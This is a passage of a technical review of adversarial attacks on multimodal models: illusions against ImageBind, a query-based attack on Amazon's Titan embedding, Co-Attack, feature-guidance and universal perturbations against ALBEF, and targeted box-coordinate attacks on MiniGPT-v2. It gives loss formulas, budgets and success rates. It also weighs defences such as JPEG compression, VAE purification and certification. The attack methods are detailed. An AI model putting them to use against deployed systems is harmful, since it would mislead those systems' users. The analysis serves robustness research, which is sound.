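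They also aligned thermal images of street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind vectors as input, what the images showed. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

This generality is limited to components that use the encoder's final vector. A detector used for grounding may instead use earlier features or a version of the encoder with different weights.

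### Attacks without the weights

Illusions also worked on encoders whose weights the attacker did not use, provided the encoders were closely related. Zhang and colleagues computed illusions on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Illusions made on the transformer fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time, while those made on the ResNet never fooled ImageBind but fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time. Illusions optimised on both models at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

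The 90% figure comes from a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, provided for compatibility with CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version. ImageBind maps every kind of input into the space of a transformer-based CLIP model, so these transfers are between closely related models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in untargeted attacks on LLaVA, a multimodal language model. Transfer was high among CLIP-based image encoders but limited between different families of encoder, even when the language model was the same.

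The test on Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding, was closer to a real attack because Titan's design and weights are secret. Zhang and colleagues used a random search that needs only the vectors the service returns. It fooled the classifier on 30% of 50 images. Only 3% of illusions made on OpenCLIP transferred directly, but starting the search from those illusions raised the success rate to 42%. This took about 18,000 queries per image, which cost roughly a dollar at Amazon's price.

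In this setting the adversarial pairs were less similar than true pairs, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.47, partly because Zhang and colleagues stopped each search once it had fooled the classifier. On ImageBind the query-based attack succeeded 98% of the time, again with a lower average similarity (0.26) than natural pairs (0.29). None of the images that BindDiffusion generated from these illusions got the target label. When the search ran for its full 100,000 queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated images got the target label. An attacker who wants to mislead many kinds of system therefore needs a closer match than one who only wants to change a label.

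### Would a guarantee help?

Zhang and colleagues first tried JPEG compression as a defence, since it removes fine detail. It cut the success of ordinary illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then added an approximation of JPEG to the attack, so that PGD optimised the illusions to survive compression, and success rose again to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

Certified robustness is meant to end the contest between attacks and defenses by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the output. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it would protect shared embeddings. Certification normally applies to a classifier with known labels, whereas an encoder serves tasks that are not specified in advance. They also argue that there is no right size to certify. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they show one change larger than 0.3 that leaves a picture looking the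 same and another smaller than 0.3 that turns it into a different picture. A limit below 0.3 leaves some attacks possible, and a higher one would force the encoder to treat different pictures as alike. Finally, they point out that the embeddings of matching images and texts are so weakly aligned that an attacker could still find closer pairs.

The example shows that no single pixel limit captures what a picture means. But the paper's attacks used budgets of at most 32/255, or about 0.13, and mostly 16/255, or 0.06. A guarantee at 0.13 would rule out all of them while staying well below 0.3. Weak alignment does not rule out a useful guarantee either. By the flip condition, proving that an attack moves $v$ by less than the margin divided by $\lVert t'-t\rVert$ is enough to show that $t$ stays ahead of $t'$, however low both scores are. Small margins make such a proof harder to obtain, but it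 would still be useful.

The objection about unknown tasks is also weaker than it was. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) presents a way to certify CLIP classifiers when a user types new labels. It treats each new classifier as a slightly altered version of one already certified. The method uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the theory to vision-language models more generally, provided that the classifier used to compare outputs has a limited error rate. Both methods certify the answers to a task, not the embedding itself, so Zhang and colleagues are still right that no single guarantee covers every use.

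The small size of the guarantee is probably the greater practical problem. Smoothing usually limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation across all pixel values. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 16/255 gives a length of 24, far more than smoothing normally certifies for photographs. Researchers have also trained CLIP encoders on adversarial images, as *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) recounts. This training can improve robustness but gives no such guarantee.

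### Cleaning the image and taking a vote

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., November 2025) proposes a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged. Before an image reaches ImageBind, a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses it into a short code and rebuilds it. The VAE was trained on natural images, so the rebuilt image tends to lose the perturbation's unnatural fine pattern. The code is partly random, so the defence can make ten slightly different versions of the image, run the task on each and return the most common answer.

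The defence was tested on ImageBind illusions from the earlier work, with image generation by BindDiffusion as the task. Without the defence, a classifier ranked the target label first for 62% of the generated images and in its top five for 90%. With the defence, these rates fell to 0% and 2%. The classifier then ranked the correct label first for 43% of images and in its top five for 68%, about the same as for clean photographs without any defence (42% and 66%).

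Blocking the target was easier than recovering the correct label. Plain JPEG compression also reduced the target's rates to 0% and 2% in the same comparison, but the correct label came first for only 25% of pictures. A single pass through the VAE put the correct label first for 22%, so the vote contributed about half of the recovery. The similarity between the attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.11 to 0.82. The paper's introduction describes this as similarity to the correct text, but a clean image scores exactly 1, so the comparison must be between images. Akbarian and colleagues report less than 2% extra running time, which seems to include the VAE but not the ten runs of the task that the vote requires.

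Akbarian and colleagues did test this defence against an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence, by letting the attacker optimise through the VAE. No attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps, and most had a similarity to the target below 0.19. Attacks on the undefended system generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Akbarian and colleagues suggest that the VAE disrupts the attacker's gradients, in which case PGD may fail even though successful illusions exist. They do not describe averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence, or a search without gradients like the one used on Titan. When discussing earlier work, they also describe the setting as one where the attacker cannot optimise through the VAE, which contradicts the experiment.

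### From whole images to regions

Most of these tests asked which text best fits a whole image. Grounding asks which region best fits a text, and the flip condition changes accordingly. Let $v_r$ be the vector of the right region and $v_{r'}$ that of a rival. If the attack changes them by $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_{r'}$, the rival wins for phrase $t$ when

$$(\Delta_{r'}-\Delta_r)\cdot t > (v_r-v_{r'})\cdot t$$

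An attack can change which region is chosen only if it changes the regions' scores by different amounts. In the earlier invented scores for the desk photograph, the red cup scored 0.31 and the blue cup 0.28 for "the cup left of the laptop". An attack that raised both scores by 0.5 would bring the picture much closer to the phrase, but the red cup would still score higher. A high similarity between a whole image and a text therefore does not prove that an attacker can choose the region.

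The modality gap also affects grounding differently from classification. When one image is compared with several labels, moving its vector towards the text embeddings raises all the labels' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking changes little. When several image regions compete for one phrase, moving only one region's vector across the gap gives that region an advantage for nearly every phrase. The blue cup might then also be chosen for "the laptop". Testing other phrases would show that such an attack had raised one region's score for text in general, rather than swapping the two cups for one description.

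Some grounding systems cut out each candidate region and embed it as a separate picture. An illusion should work on them almost directly, because the attacker can perturb the blue cup's pixels and leave the red cup alone. However, a small region gives the attacker fewer pixel values to change. The blue cup has 36,000, about a quarter of the number in a 224-by-224 image. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack was weaker on thermal images, which have one channel instead of three, and suspected that the smaller number of values was the reason. In a detector such as OWL-ViT, the regions are tokens from a single pass through the encoder, so changing pixels on one cup can also affect the other cup's vector. The illusion experiments did not test this kind of detector.

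The question matters in practice because robots such as CLIPort and TidyBot use CLIP to interpret what they see. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an even simpler weakness in the shared space. A word printed on an object can raise the picture's similarity to that word and compete with the object's appearance.

The closest evidence on regions comes from models built from CLIP. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP and DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned for object detection, using the same type of image encoder in both. The attacks were untargeted PGD with a total perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured how often CLIP ranked the right caption first, and scored DenseCLIP by mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection metric.

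| Attack computed on | DenseCLIP: mAP | CLIP: right caption first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2% |
| CLIP only | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP only | 0.0 | 42.1% |
| Both at once | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.2% |

An attack that almost completely destroyed CLIP's matching of images and captions lowered the score of a detector built from CLIP by less than four points. An attack on the detector ruined detection but barely affected CLIP's matching. A weakness in CLIP's final vector evidently does not automatically carry over to a detector built from it.

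Optimising against both models at once did not solve the problem, because their gradients often pointed in different directions and the detector's dominated. Liu and colleagues therefore split the perturbation budget, using 6/255 on DenseCLIP first and then 2/255 on CLIP, which harmed both. The same method on ZegCLIP, a segmentation model, cut the segmentation score by 74.9% and caption retrieval by 91.7%. The paper gives the reduction in DenseCLIP's score as 78.8% in one place and 89.8% in another, but only the first agrees with the fall from 24.0 to 5.1. Liu and colleagues present these results as improved transfer, although the combined attack used both models' gradients. The 20.3 and 42.1% in the table are the figures for an attack on a model whose gradients it did not use.

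DenseCLIP and ZegCLIP were trained with text but take only an image at test time. They never have to match a phrase to one of two similar objects, so they are not grounding systems in the sense used here. The collapse in their scores shows damage to the features they use to find and classify objects. It does not show whether an attack could leave two similar objects recognisable and still cause a grounding system to match the phrase to the wrong one.

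## Attacks on models that fuse image and text by cross-attention

Unlike DenseCLIP, ALBEF takes a phrase as input at test time, so an attack can make it match that phrase to the wrong object. The grounding experiments below all test ALBEF or one of two closely related models on RefCOCO+, the dataset without location words.

### How ALBEF chooses a box

Li and colleagues trained ALBEF without bounding boxes. They trained its matching score on true image-text pairs and on "hard negatives", which are mismatched pairs that score high on the model's own contrastive similarity. A photograph of a red cup with a caption about a blue cup would be a good hard negative. *Focusing On Targets For Improving Weakly Supervised Visual Grounding* (2023) describes how researchers adapt ALBEF to grounding by fine-tuning it on images and phrases, again without boxes.

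The location comes from Grad-CAM. In the third cross-attention layer, each word token $i$ gives each image patch $j$ an attention weight $A_{ij}$. Grad-CAM multiplies this weight by the gradient of the matching score $s$, ignores negative gradients, and combines the results over the $N$ tokens of the phrase:

$$H_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}\right)$$

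A patch gets a high value in the heatmap if the words attend to it and attending to it more would raise the matching score. ALBEF splits an image of 384 by 384 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, so the heatmap has 576 cells. The red cup in the desk photograph covers about 12 of them.

A separate detector proposes boxes in advance, and the system uses the heatmap to rank them, as Zhang, Yi and Sang explain in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022). Li and colleagues reported accuracies of 58.46% on RefCOCO+'s validation split, 65.89% on testA and 46.25% on testB. When they derived the heatmap from the contrastive score, which ALBEF computes before fusion, accuracy was about six or seven points lower on each split.

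Because the boxes are fixed, an attack can change only which box ALBEF selects, not the position or size of the boxes. ALBEF therefore gives a cleaner test of the association step than a model that predicts its own boxes. However, a detector may propose two boxes for one object, one of them too large to count as correct, and an attack may merely switch the selection between them. Scrambled visual features can also shift the heatmap anywhere, so a change in the selected box does not prove that the objects were still recognisable.

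The two cups have boxes of equal size, so ALBEF picks the box with more heat. If an attack halves the heat everywhere, ALBEF still picks the red cup, however poor the overall match has become.

### Changing the image and the phrase together

Zhang, Yi and Sang published the first systematic study of attacks on models of this kind. They changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, using ten steps of PGD, and replaced one word with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest substitutes. They found that the two changes can cancel out. In one example, altering only the image changed ALBEF's answer, but altering both the image and the text, each independently of the other, did not.

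Their Co-Attack avoids this by changing the word first and then computing the image perturbation with the new text in place. For a fused model such as ALBEF, let $E(x,t)$ be the output of the fusion layers for image $x$ and text $t$, and let $x'$ and $t'$ be the altered versions. The attack maximises

$$D\big(E(x',t'),\,E(x,t')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(x',t'),\,E(x,t)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\alpha$ is 3. The first term rewards an image change that still has an effect after the word has changed. The second rewards a large combined movement away from the original pair. CLIP has no fused output, so for CLIP the attack pushes the image's vector away from its original position and from the vector of the altered text.

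Before combining the changes in this way, they measured which of ALBEF's internal outputs an attacker should target. A transformer encoder produces one vector for each image patch or word and one summary vector for the whole input. The table gives the success rates of attacks on these outputs on the RefCOCO+ validation split.

| Output that the attack pushes away | Image changed | One word changed | Both |
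|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector before fusion | 5.31% | 10.45% | 14.85% |
| All vectors before fusion | 12.03% | 8.44% | 16.50% |
| Summary vector after fusion | 12.81% | 9.27% | 16.77% |
| All vectors after fusion | 15.97% | 9.82% | 19.21% |

These rates appear to be percentage points of accuracy lost. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the one-word attack lowered accuracy from 58.44% to 49.17%, a loss of 9.27 points, which equals the table's figure for the summary vector after fusion. If the rates are percentage points, even the strongest setting left about two thirds of ALBEF's correct answers intact.

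Attacks on the image were more effective when they targeted the outputs after fusion. With the same budget, targeting all the fused vectors caused a drop of 15.97 points, compared with 12.03 for all the image encoder's vectors. The difference of about four points is some evidence that an attacker benefits from optimising through the layers that combine words with image patches.

Zhang, Yi and Sang also published heatmaps for one RefCOCO+ example. Changing only the image or only the text hardly altered the map, and changing both independently left noticeable heat on the right object. Co-Attack moved the heat elsewhere. In Zheng and colleagues' later test, Co-Attack lowered validation accuracy to 36.61%, compared with 42.13% when the image and text were changed independently.

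### Pushing the pair towards "no match"

Much of a vector's movement may not affect the answer, so Zheng and colleagues' feature guidance attack uses the weights of the model's final classifier to choose the direction of movement.

ALBEF's matching classifier has two weight vectors, $w_m$ for "match" and $w_n$ for "no match". If $e$ is the vector that reaches it, the general attack loss reduces in this two-way case to

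$$L = -\ln p_{\text{match}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,e\cdot(w_n - w_m)}\right)$$

where the $e$ in the exponent's base is the usual mathematical constant. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the vector is $(1-p_{\text{match}})(w_n-w_m)$, so every step pushes it away from "match" and towards "no match". For this classifier, the method is the same as ordinary PGD with "match" as the correct label.

Zheng and colleagues compared the attacks on grounding and visual entailment, in which ALBEF classifies an image as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. All the attacks except the patch attack used a budget of 2/255 and ten steps. The figures are accuracies.

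| Attack | Entailment | Grounding: val | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.91% | 58.44% | 65.91% | 46.25% |
| One word changed | 55.09% | 49.17% | 54.05% | 39.27% |
| Image pushed from its original output | 42.72% | 45.78% | 51.48% | 36.16% |
| Co-Attack | 19.36% | 36.61% | 39.87% | 30.21% |
| Feature guidance, image only | 5.66% | 36.54% | 42.18% | 29.33% |
| Feature guidance, image and one word | 2.78% | 34.11% | 38.16% | 28.86% |
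| Feature guidance, patch only | 5.23% | 55.92% | 64.23% | 45.26% |

Feature guidance almost eliminated correct answers on entailment, but ALBEF still grounded more than a third of the validation phrases correctly. The contrast is greatest for the patch attack, which can change pixels freely within a randomly placed area covering 2% of the image. It reduced entailment accuracy to 5.23% but lowered grounding accuracy by only 2.5 points.

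How ALBEF locates objects probably explains much of this. Entailment uses the classifier's decision, so an attack that reverses the decision succeeds. Grounding uses only the relative heat in different boxes, so an attack can lower the matching score for the whole photograph and still leave the red cup as the region that contributes most to it. Confirming this would require checking that the matching score fell sharply on the same images whose boxes stayed correct.

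### Captions that rescue a transferred attack

These attacks all require the target's weights. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied transfer attacks between such models. Its main target was TCL, which has ALBEF's architecture but a different contrastive loss. It focused mostly on retrieval, which means finding the caption that belongs to an image, or the reverse.

Co-Attack often failed to transfer from ALBEF to TCL because an image has several correct captions. The attack pushed the image away from one caption on ALBEF, but for 50.5% of the images that had fooled ALBEF, the altered image was still close to another correct caption on TCL.

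Set-level guidance uses all the captions. It first changes a word in each caption $t_i$ so that the caption moves away from the image. It then searches for an altered image that is far from all the altered captions $t'_i$ at several sizes:

$$\max_{x'}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(f(x'_s),\ g(t'_i)\big)$$

Here $x'_s$ is the altered image at scale $s$, and $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. Finally, the attack changes the caption again to move it away from the altered image. Using a range of captions and image sizes makes the perturbation less specific to one model. On TCL, the share of images rescued by another caption fell to 28.9%. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the attack succeeded against TCL 45.84% of the time when the task was to find an image's caption, compared with 15.21% for Co-Attack.

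Lu and colleagues also report a higher success rate than earlier attacks on visual grounding, but their objective has no term for regions. Captions of the desk photograph would mention the cups and the laptop together, so pushing the image away from all the captions does not favor the blue cup over the red one.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any image, instead of computing a new one for each image. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network, C-PGC, to generate such a perturbation.

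The network turns a small fixed block of random numbers into a pattern $\delta$. During training it also receives the captions' vectors through cross-attention, and the training loss is contrastive learning with the labels reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \log \frac{\sum_{i,j} s(x_i+\delta,\ t_j)}{\sum_{i,j} s(x_i+\delta,\ t_j) + \sum_{i,k} s(x_i+\delta,\ \tilde t_k)}$$

The $x_i$ are versions of one image at different sizes, the $t_j$ are its true captions, and the $\tilde t_k$ are captions of another image, chosen because they lie far from the first image. The function $s$ grows with the cosine similarity. Minimising the loss pushes the altered image away from its own captions and towards the wrong ones. A smaller term pushes it away from its original vector. The attack creates a universal replacement word in a similar way and substitutes it for the sentence's most influential word.

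Fang and colleagues trained C-PGC on RefCOCO+'s training images and tested it on ALBEF, TCL and X-VLM. X-VLM extends ALBEF by learning to match text with parts of images as well as whole images. The table shows validation accuracy.

| Target | No attack | Learned on ALBEF | Learned on TCL | Learned on X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 58.4% | 37.1% | 42.2% | 37.6% |
| TCL | 59.6% | 43.6% | 39.0% | 39.5% |
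| X-VLM | 70.8% | 51.8% | 52.7% | 33.1% |

The pattern and word from X-VLM harmed ALBEF almost as much as the pair from ALBEF itself. In retrieval on a different dataset, however, the X-VLM pair made ALBEF choose a wrong caption in only 24.46% of cases, compared with 90.13% for the ALBEF pair.

Using one pattern for all images requires a larger change than computing a separate perturbation for each image. C-PGC, which uses one pattern, needed 12/255 to bring ALBEF to 37.1%, while Co-Attack, which perturbs each image separately, reached 36.61% with 2/255. Both attacks also changed one word. In retrieval tests, Fang and colleagues found that 4/255 was too small for the universal pattern to work well.

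*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) presents the hierarchical refinement attack (HRA), which adjusts the universal pattern by PGD over a whole dataset, without a generator. Each update combines the current gradient with past gradients and with gradients from a few trial steps ahead, so that the pattern does not overfit to the source model. To find replacement words, HRA hides each word in the training captions in turn and measures how much the caption's vector changes. It then tries the most influential words in other sentences and keeps those that disrupt the sentences most. One variant puts the new word in a random position, and another replaces the phrase's most important word.

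Zhang, Bai and Huang learned the perturbations on Flickr30K, a dataset of captioned photographs, and tested them on an ALBEF model for grounding on RefCOCO+. All the attacks used a budget of 12/255. C-PGC and HRA also replaced one word, while the others changed only the image. The "SGA" in their comparison aggregates gradients over many images and is unrelated to the set-level guidance attack with the same initials.

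| Attack | Learned on ALBEF: val | testA | testB | Learned on CLIP: val |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.24% | 56.71% | 44.79% | 51.24% |
| AdvCLIP | 48.21% | 52.48% | 40.99% | 50.45% |
| SGA (gradient aggregation) | 47.64% | 52.79% | 38.58% | 49.43% |
| FD-UAP | 46.08% | 51.36% | 36.53% | 49.09% |
| ETU | 45.49% | 49.70% | 38.00% | 48.50% |
| C-PGC | 39.22% | 42.82% | 33.83% | 41.59% |
| HRA, random word | 32.60% | 32.80% | 28.00% | 34.21% |
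| HRA, important word | 31.58% | 32.01% | 28.37% | 32.85% |

Without an attack, this model scored about seven points below Li and colleagues' published accuracy on the validation split, nine points below on testA and 1.5 points below on testB. Zhang, Bai and Huang do not explain the gap. The rows can be compared with one another, but comparing them with results from other papers requires caution.

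### How much of the damage comes from the word?

In the table, attacks that change the phrase do much more damage than attacks that leave it alone. With ALBEF as the source model, the image-only attacks lowered the grounding score on the validation split by 3.0 to 5.8 points, while C-PGC lowered it by 12.0 and HRA's stronger variant by 19.7. HRA may well have the better image perturbation, but the grounding test does not separate its effect from that of the changed word.

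Zhang, Bai and Huang separated the effects of the changed word and the image perturbation on retrieval. They computed HRA on CLIP and measured how often it made ALBEF retrieve the wrong image for a caption. The full attack succeeded 70.28% of the time, compared with 57.95% without the image perturbation and 21.23% without the changed word. Grounding also uses text to find something visual, so the changed word probably caused much of the attack's effect there too. In Zheng and colleagues' test, changing a single word and leaving the image intact lowered ALBEF's grounding score by 9.3 points.

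Replacing one word also changes a short RefCOCO+ phrase much more than a full caption. If the attack replaces "red" in "red cup", the phrase no longer says which cup the user means, so a box around the blue cup is a reasonable answer, but it is still scored as an error. Zhang, Bai and Huang acknowledge that readers can notice their inserted words. Zheng and colleagues also object that in practice attackers can seldom edit what a user types, whereas they can often supply the image.

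### Why attacks that ruin retrieval do less to grounding

The universal pattern ETU, learned on ALBEF, made ALBEF choose a wrong caption 83% of the time but lowered grounding accuracy by only 5.8 points. Zhang, Bai and Huang attribute such differences to the data, the models and the tasks, and suggest that retrieval depends on the overall similarity of image and text while other tasks need finer detail. They did not test these explanations separately, but some of the published numbers are relevant to them.

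The images used to train an attack seem to affect its strength. In Fang and colleagues' test, C-PGC trained on RefCOCO+ lowered ALBEF's accuracy on the validation split by 21.3 points, while in the HRA comparison, C-PGC trained on Flickr30K lowered it by 12.0. Both tests used the same budget and ALBEF as the source model, but the accuracy before the attack differed. Attacks on caption matching can also weaken when they are trained on grounding images. When Zhang, Bai and Huang trained ETU on RefCOCO+, its success rate at making ALBEF choose a wrong caption fell from 83% to 16%.

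Retrieval and grounding also use different outputs of the model, so attacking the vectors used for retrieval has much less effect on the grounding heatmap. To find a caption, ALBEF first makes a shortlist using the summary vectors from before fusion, then applies its matching score. In Zhang, Yi and Sang's experiments, altering the image to shift its summary vector before fusion had a success rate of 48.7% on caption retrieval and 5.3% on grounding. Attacking the summary vector after fusion had a success rate of 20.5% on retrieval and 12.8% on grounding.

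Overfitting to the source model explains less of the effect on grounding than of the success on retrieval. Changing the source from ALBEF to CLIP cut ETU's success rate on ALBEF's caption retrieval from 83% to 13%, but its effect on grounding fell only from 5.8 points to 2.7. HRA's effect on grounding hardly changed, going from 19.7 points to 18.4. However, HRA replaces words in the text, and a replaced word would harm the target whichever model the attacker used to find it.

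Retrieval and grounding scores have different lower limits. In the standard Flickr30K test, a model must choose among thousands of captions, so a small error can easily put a wrong one first. ALBEF chooses among a limited number of boxes, and even a useless heatmap will sometimes select the right one, especially if the object is large or prominent. The strongest attacks end at similar accuracies on testB: 28.9% for feature guidance with a changed word, 28.4% for HRA, and 28.8% for C-PGC on X-VLM, whose accuracy was 61.8% before the attack. These figures may be close to the accuracy that remains when the heatmap carries no information about the phrase. Ranking the same boxes with random heatmaps would test this.

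### Damaged features or a changed match

The universal attacks C-PGC and HRA optimise through the separate image and text encoders, not the cross-attention layers, because they must also work on models without fusion. Any harm their patterns do to grounding therefore enters through the image features. The same patterns reduce performance on retrieval and captioning, which suggests general damage to those features more than a specific change in which object the model matches to a phrase.

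Co-Attack and feature guidance optimise through fusion, but they are designed to make the whole image-text pair look different or mismatched. Neither has a term that favours the blue cup. To swap the cups, an attacker could maximise the heat in the blue cup's box minus the heat in the red cup's. The heat already contains a gradient, so PGD would have to differentiate through that gradient, which is possible but takes more computation.

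A small experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests a simpler way. They optimised a patch to bring the image's vector closer to that of a chosen text, then gave ALBEF that text as the prompt. In their examples, the heat moved from the right object to the patch. If an attacker put such a patch on the blue cup and used "red cup" as the text, the heat would fall inside a box the detector had already supplied. The untargeted patch in the accuracy test lacked this advantage, because it was placed at random and optimised to lower the match.

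## Attacks on language models that write box coordinates

ALBEF chooses among boxes that a detector has already drawn, so an attack can change only which box it chooses. A multimodal language model writes the box itself, so an attacker can try to make it write any coordinates, even ones that enclose nothing. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* as the first study of this threat. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, which answers a REC prompt by writing box coordinates as ordinary text.

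They used the model's weights, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255 and ran PGD for 100 steps of 1/255. The pixel limit is eight times the one Co-Attack used on ALBEF. On clean images, MiniGPT-v2 located 81.15% of phrases correctly, averaged over eight splits of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to wrong labels in the datasets. Chen and Wei (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, checked the labels by hand and found error rates of 14% in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg.

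### Damaging the features or the coordinates

Gao and colleagues tried two untargeted attacks. The embedding attack uses only the vision encoder $f$ and pushes its output for the altered image $\hat{x}$ away from its output for the original $x$:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ \lVert f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The attacker needs neither a phrase nor a box for this. The token attack needs both, because it lowers the probability of the correct string of coordinates, such as [0.100, 0.500, 0.200, 0.700] for the red cup. Each token's probability depends on the image, the phrase and the tokens before it, so the attack solves

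$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p\big(b_i^{j} \mid b_i^{<j},\ \hat{x},\ t_i\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the phrase, $b_i^{j}$ is the $j$-th of the $L$ tokens in its true box, and $b_i^{<j}$ are the tokens before that one.

MiniGPT-v2 still answered 23.24% of phrases correctly after the embedding attack and 38.90% after the token attack. The embedding attack did more damage even though it ignored the phrase and the token attack was designed around it. The paper's text gives the token attack figure as 33.90%, but the eight results in its table average 38.90%.

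The choice of loss may explain the token attack's weaker results better than Gao and colleagues' suggestion that the attack mainly affects text generation. The token attack also changes only the image, so its whole effect passes through the same encoder. Suppose the model writes [0.101, 0.502, 0.201, 0.702] for the red cup. All four numbers are wrong, and the correct string may have become very improbable, yet the box has an IoU of 0.96 with the true one. The loss gives no extra weight to the leading digits, which matter most for the position. Later attacks on screen-clicking models address this weakness. The result shows that damaging the features is sufficient, but not that the language side is hard to attack.

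On ALBEF, by contrast, attacks on the fused outputs did more damage than attacks on the image encoder's outputs. The two kinds of attack differed mainly in which outputs they targeted, so comparing them isolates the effect of the target better than comparing two attacks with unrelated losses.

### One corner for every phrase

Gao and colleagues also tried two targeted attacks, which raise the probability of a chosen box. In the first, the "exclusive attack", the box is always in the top left corner and covers 4% of the image. On the desk photograph, this could be a box 200 pixels wide and 120 high, or [0.000, 0.000, 0.200, 0.200].

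| Attack | What the score counts | No attack | Attacked | Range over the eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Correct boxes | 81.15% | 23.24% | 12.64–35.60% |
| Token | Correct boxes | 81.15% | 38.90% | 28.65–49.60% |
| Exclusive | Boxes on the corner | 0.13% | 61.84% | 60.77–63.94% |
| Permuted | Boxes on the next object | 8.89% | 30.14% | 27.87–33.22% |

The exclusive attack gave the attacker considerable control over the output, but this is weak evidence that it changed how the model matches phrases to image regions. The corner usually contains nothing that fits the phrase, so the model has only written a particular string of digits rather than paired the phrase with a wrong object.

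Gao and colleagues describe their attack as working for any prompt, but its formula contains a single phrase, and they do not report whether an image made for "the red cup" also sends "the laptop" to the corner. An attacker could try to make one image work for many phrases by adding up their losses, as Luo and colleagues did with several prompts for OpenFlamingo. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) includes a test of this kind for referring segmentation, a related task in which a model outlines the object instead of boxing it. The perturbation is computed with one phrase per object and then tested with other phrases. However, this attack aims to stop the model from marking any object, not to make it mark a chosen place.

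### The next object's box

The permuted attack comes closest to a changed match. It puts the $N$ described objects of an image in order and gives each phrase the box of the next object, with the last phrase taking the first object's box. On the desk photograph, "the red cup" might get the blue cup's box, "the blue cup" the laptop's, and "the laptop" the red cup's. For phrase $t_i$, the attacker solves

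$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p\big(b_{(i+1)\bmod N}^{j} \mid b_{(i+1)\bmod N}^{<j},\ \hat{x},\ t_i\big)$$

This attack succeeded less often than the exclusive one. It raised the share of boxes on the next object from 8.89% to 30.14%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the corner is an easier target because it is larger and always in the same place. Size helps because a larger box can be off by more pixels and still pass the IoU threshold.

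The paper does not explain why the model wrote the next object's box for nearly 9% of phrases before any attack. The most likely cause is that the model confuses objects, since across the eight splits the rate rises almost exactly in step with the model's errors on clean images. It was 5.17% on RefCOCO testA, where the model was 89.39% accurate, and 14.1% on RefCOCO+ testB, where accuracy was 70.30%. Heavily overlapping boxes would also raise the rate, as would any image with only one described object, because the formula then returns that object's own box.

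The two testA splits offer the best evidence that the attack changed which region the model matched to a phrase, because all their phrases describe people. If the attack permuted boxes within each split, every target was another person, and a model that had only failed to recognise people would not have been especially likely to choose the target. The rate rose from 5.17% to 30.26% on RefCOCO testA and from 7.87% to 30.66% on RefCOCO+ testA, the two largest of the eight increases.

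Even a box around the intended target does not prove that the model matched the phrase to it. The exclusive attack made the model write the coordinates of a corner that contained no object, and the permuted attack may produce the blue cup's coordinates in the same way. Painting the blue cup out of the attacked image and repeating the query would test this. If the model still put its box on the bare desk where the cup had been, the attack had made it write those coordinates without matching the phrase to the cup. A different answer would be harder to interpret, because the editing might also have weakened the perturbation.

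Nor did Gao and colleagues show that a single altered image swapped all its objects. Their abstract gives this as the aim, but the objective covers one phrase at a time and the table counts phrases, not images. One altered image might send "the red cup" to the blue cup, while a different one sends "the blue cup" to the laptop. A full permutation needs one image that satisfies all the phrases together:

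$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p\big(b_{(i+1)\bmod N}^{j} \mid b_{(i+1)\bmod N}^{<j},\ \hat{x},\ t_i\big)$$

If each of three phrases succeeded independently 30% of the time, all three would succeed together on fewer than 3% of images. The true figure could be higher or lower, since phrases that share an image are probably not independent.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

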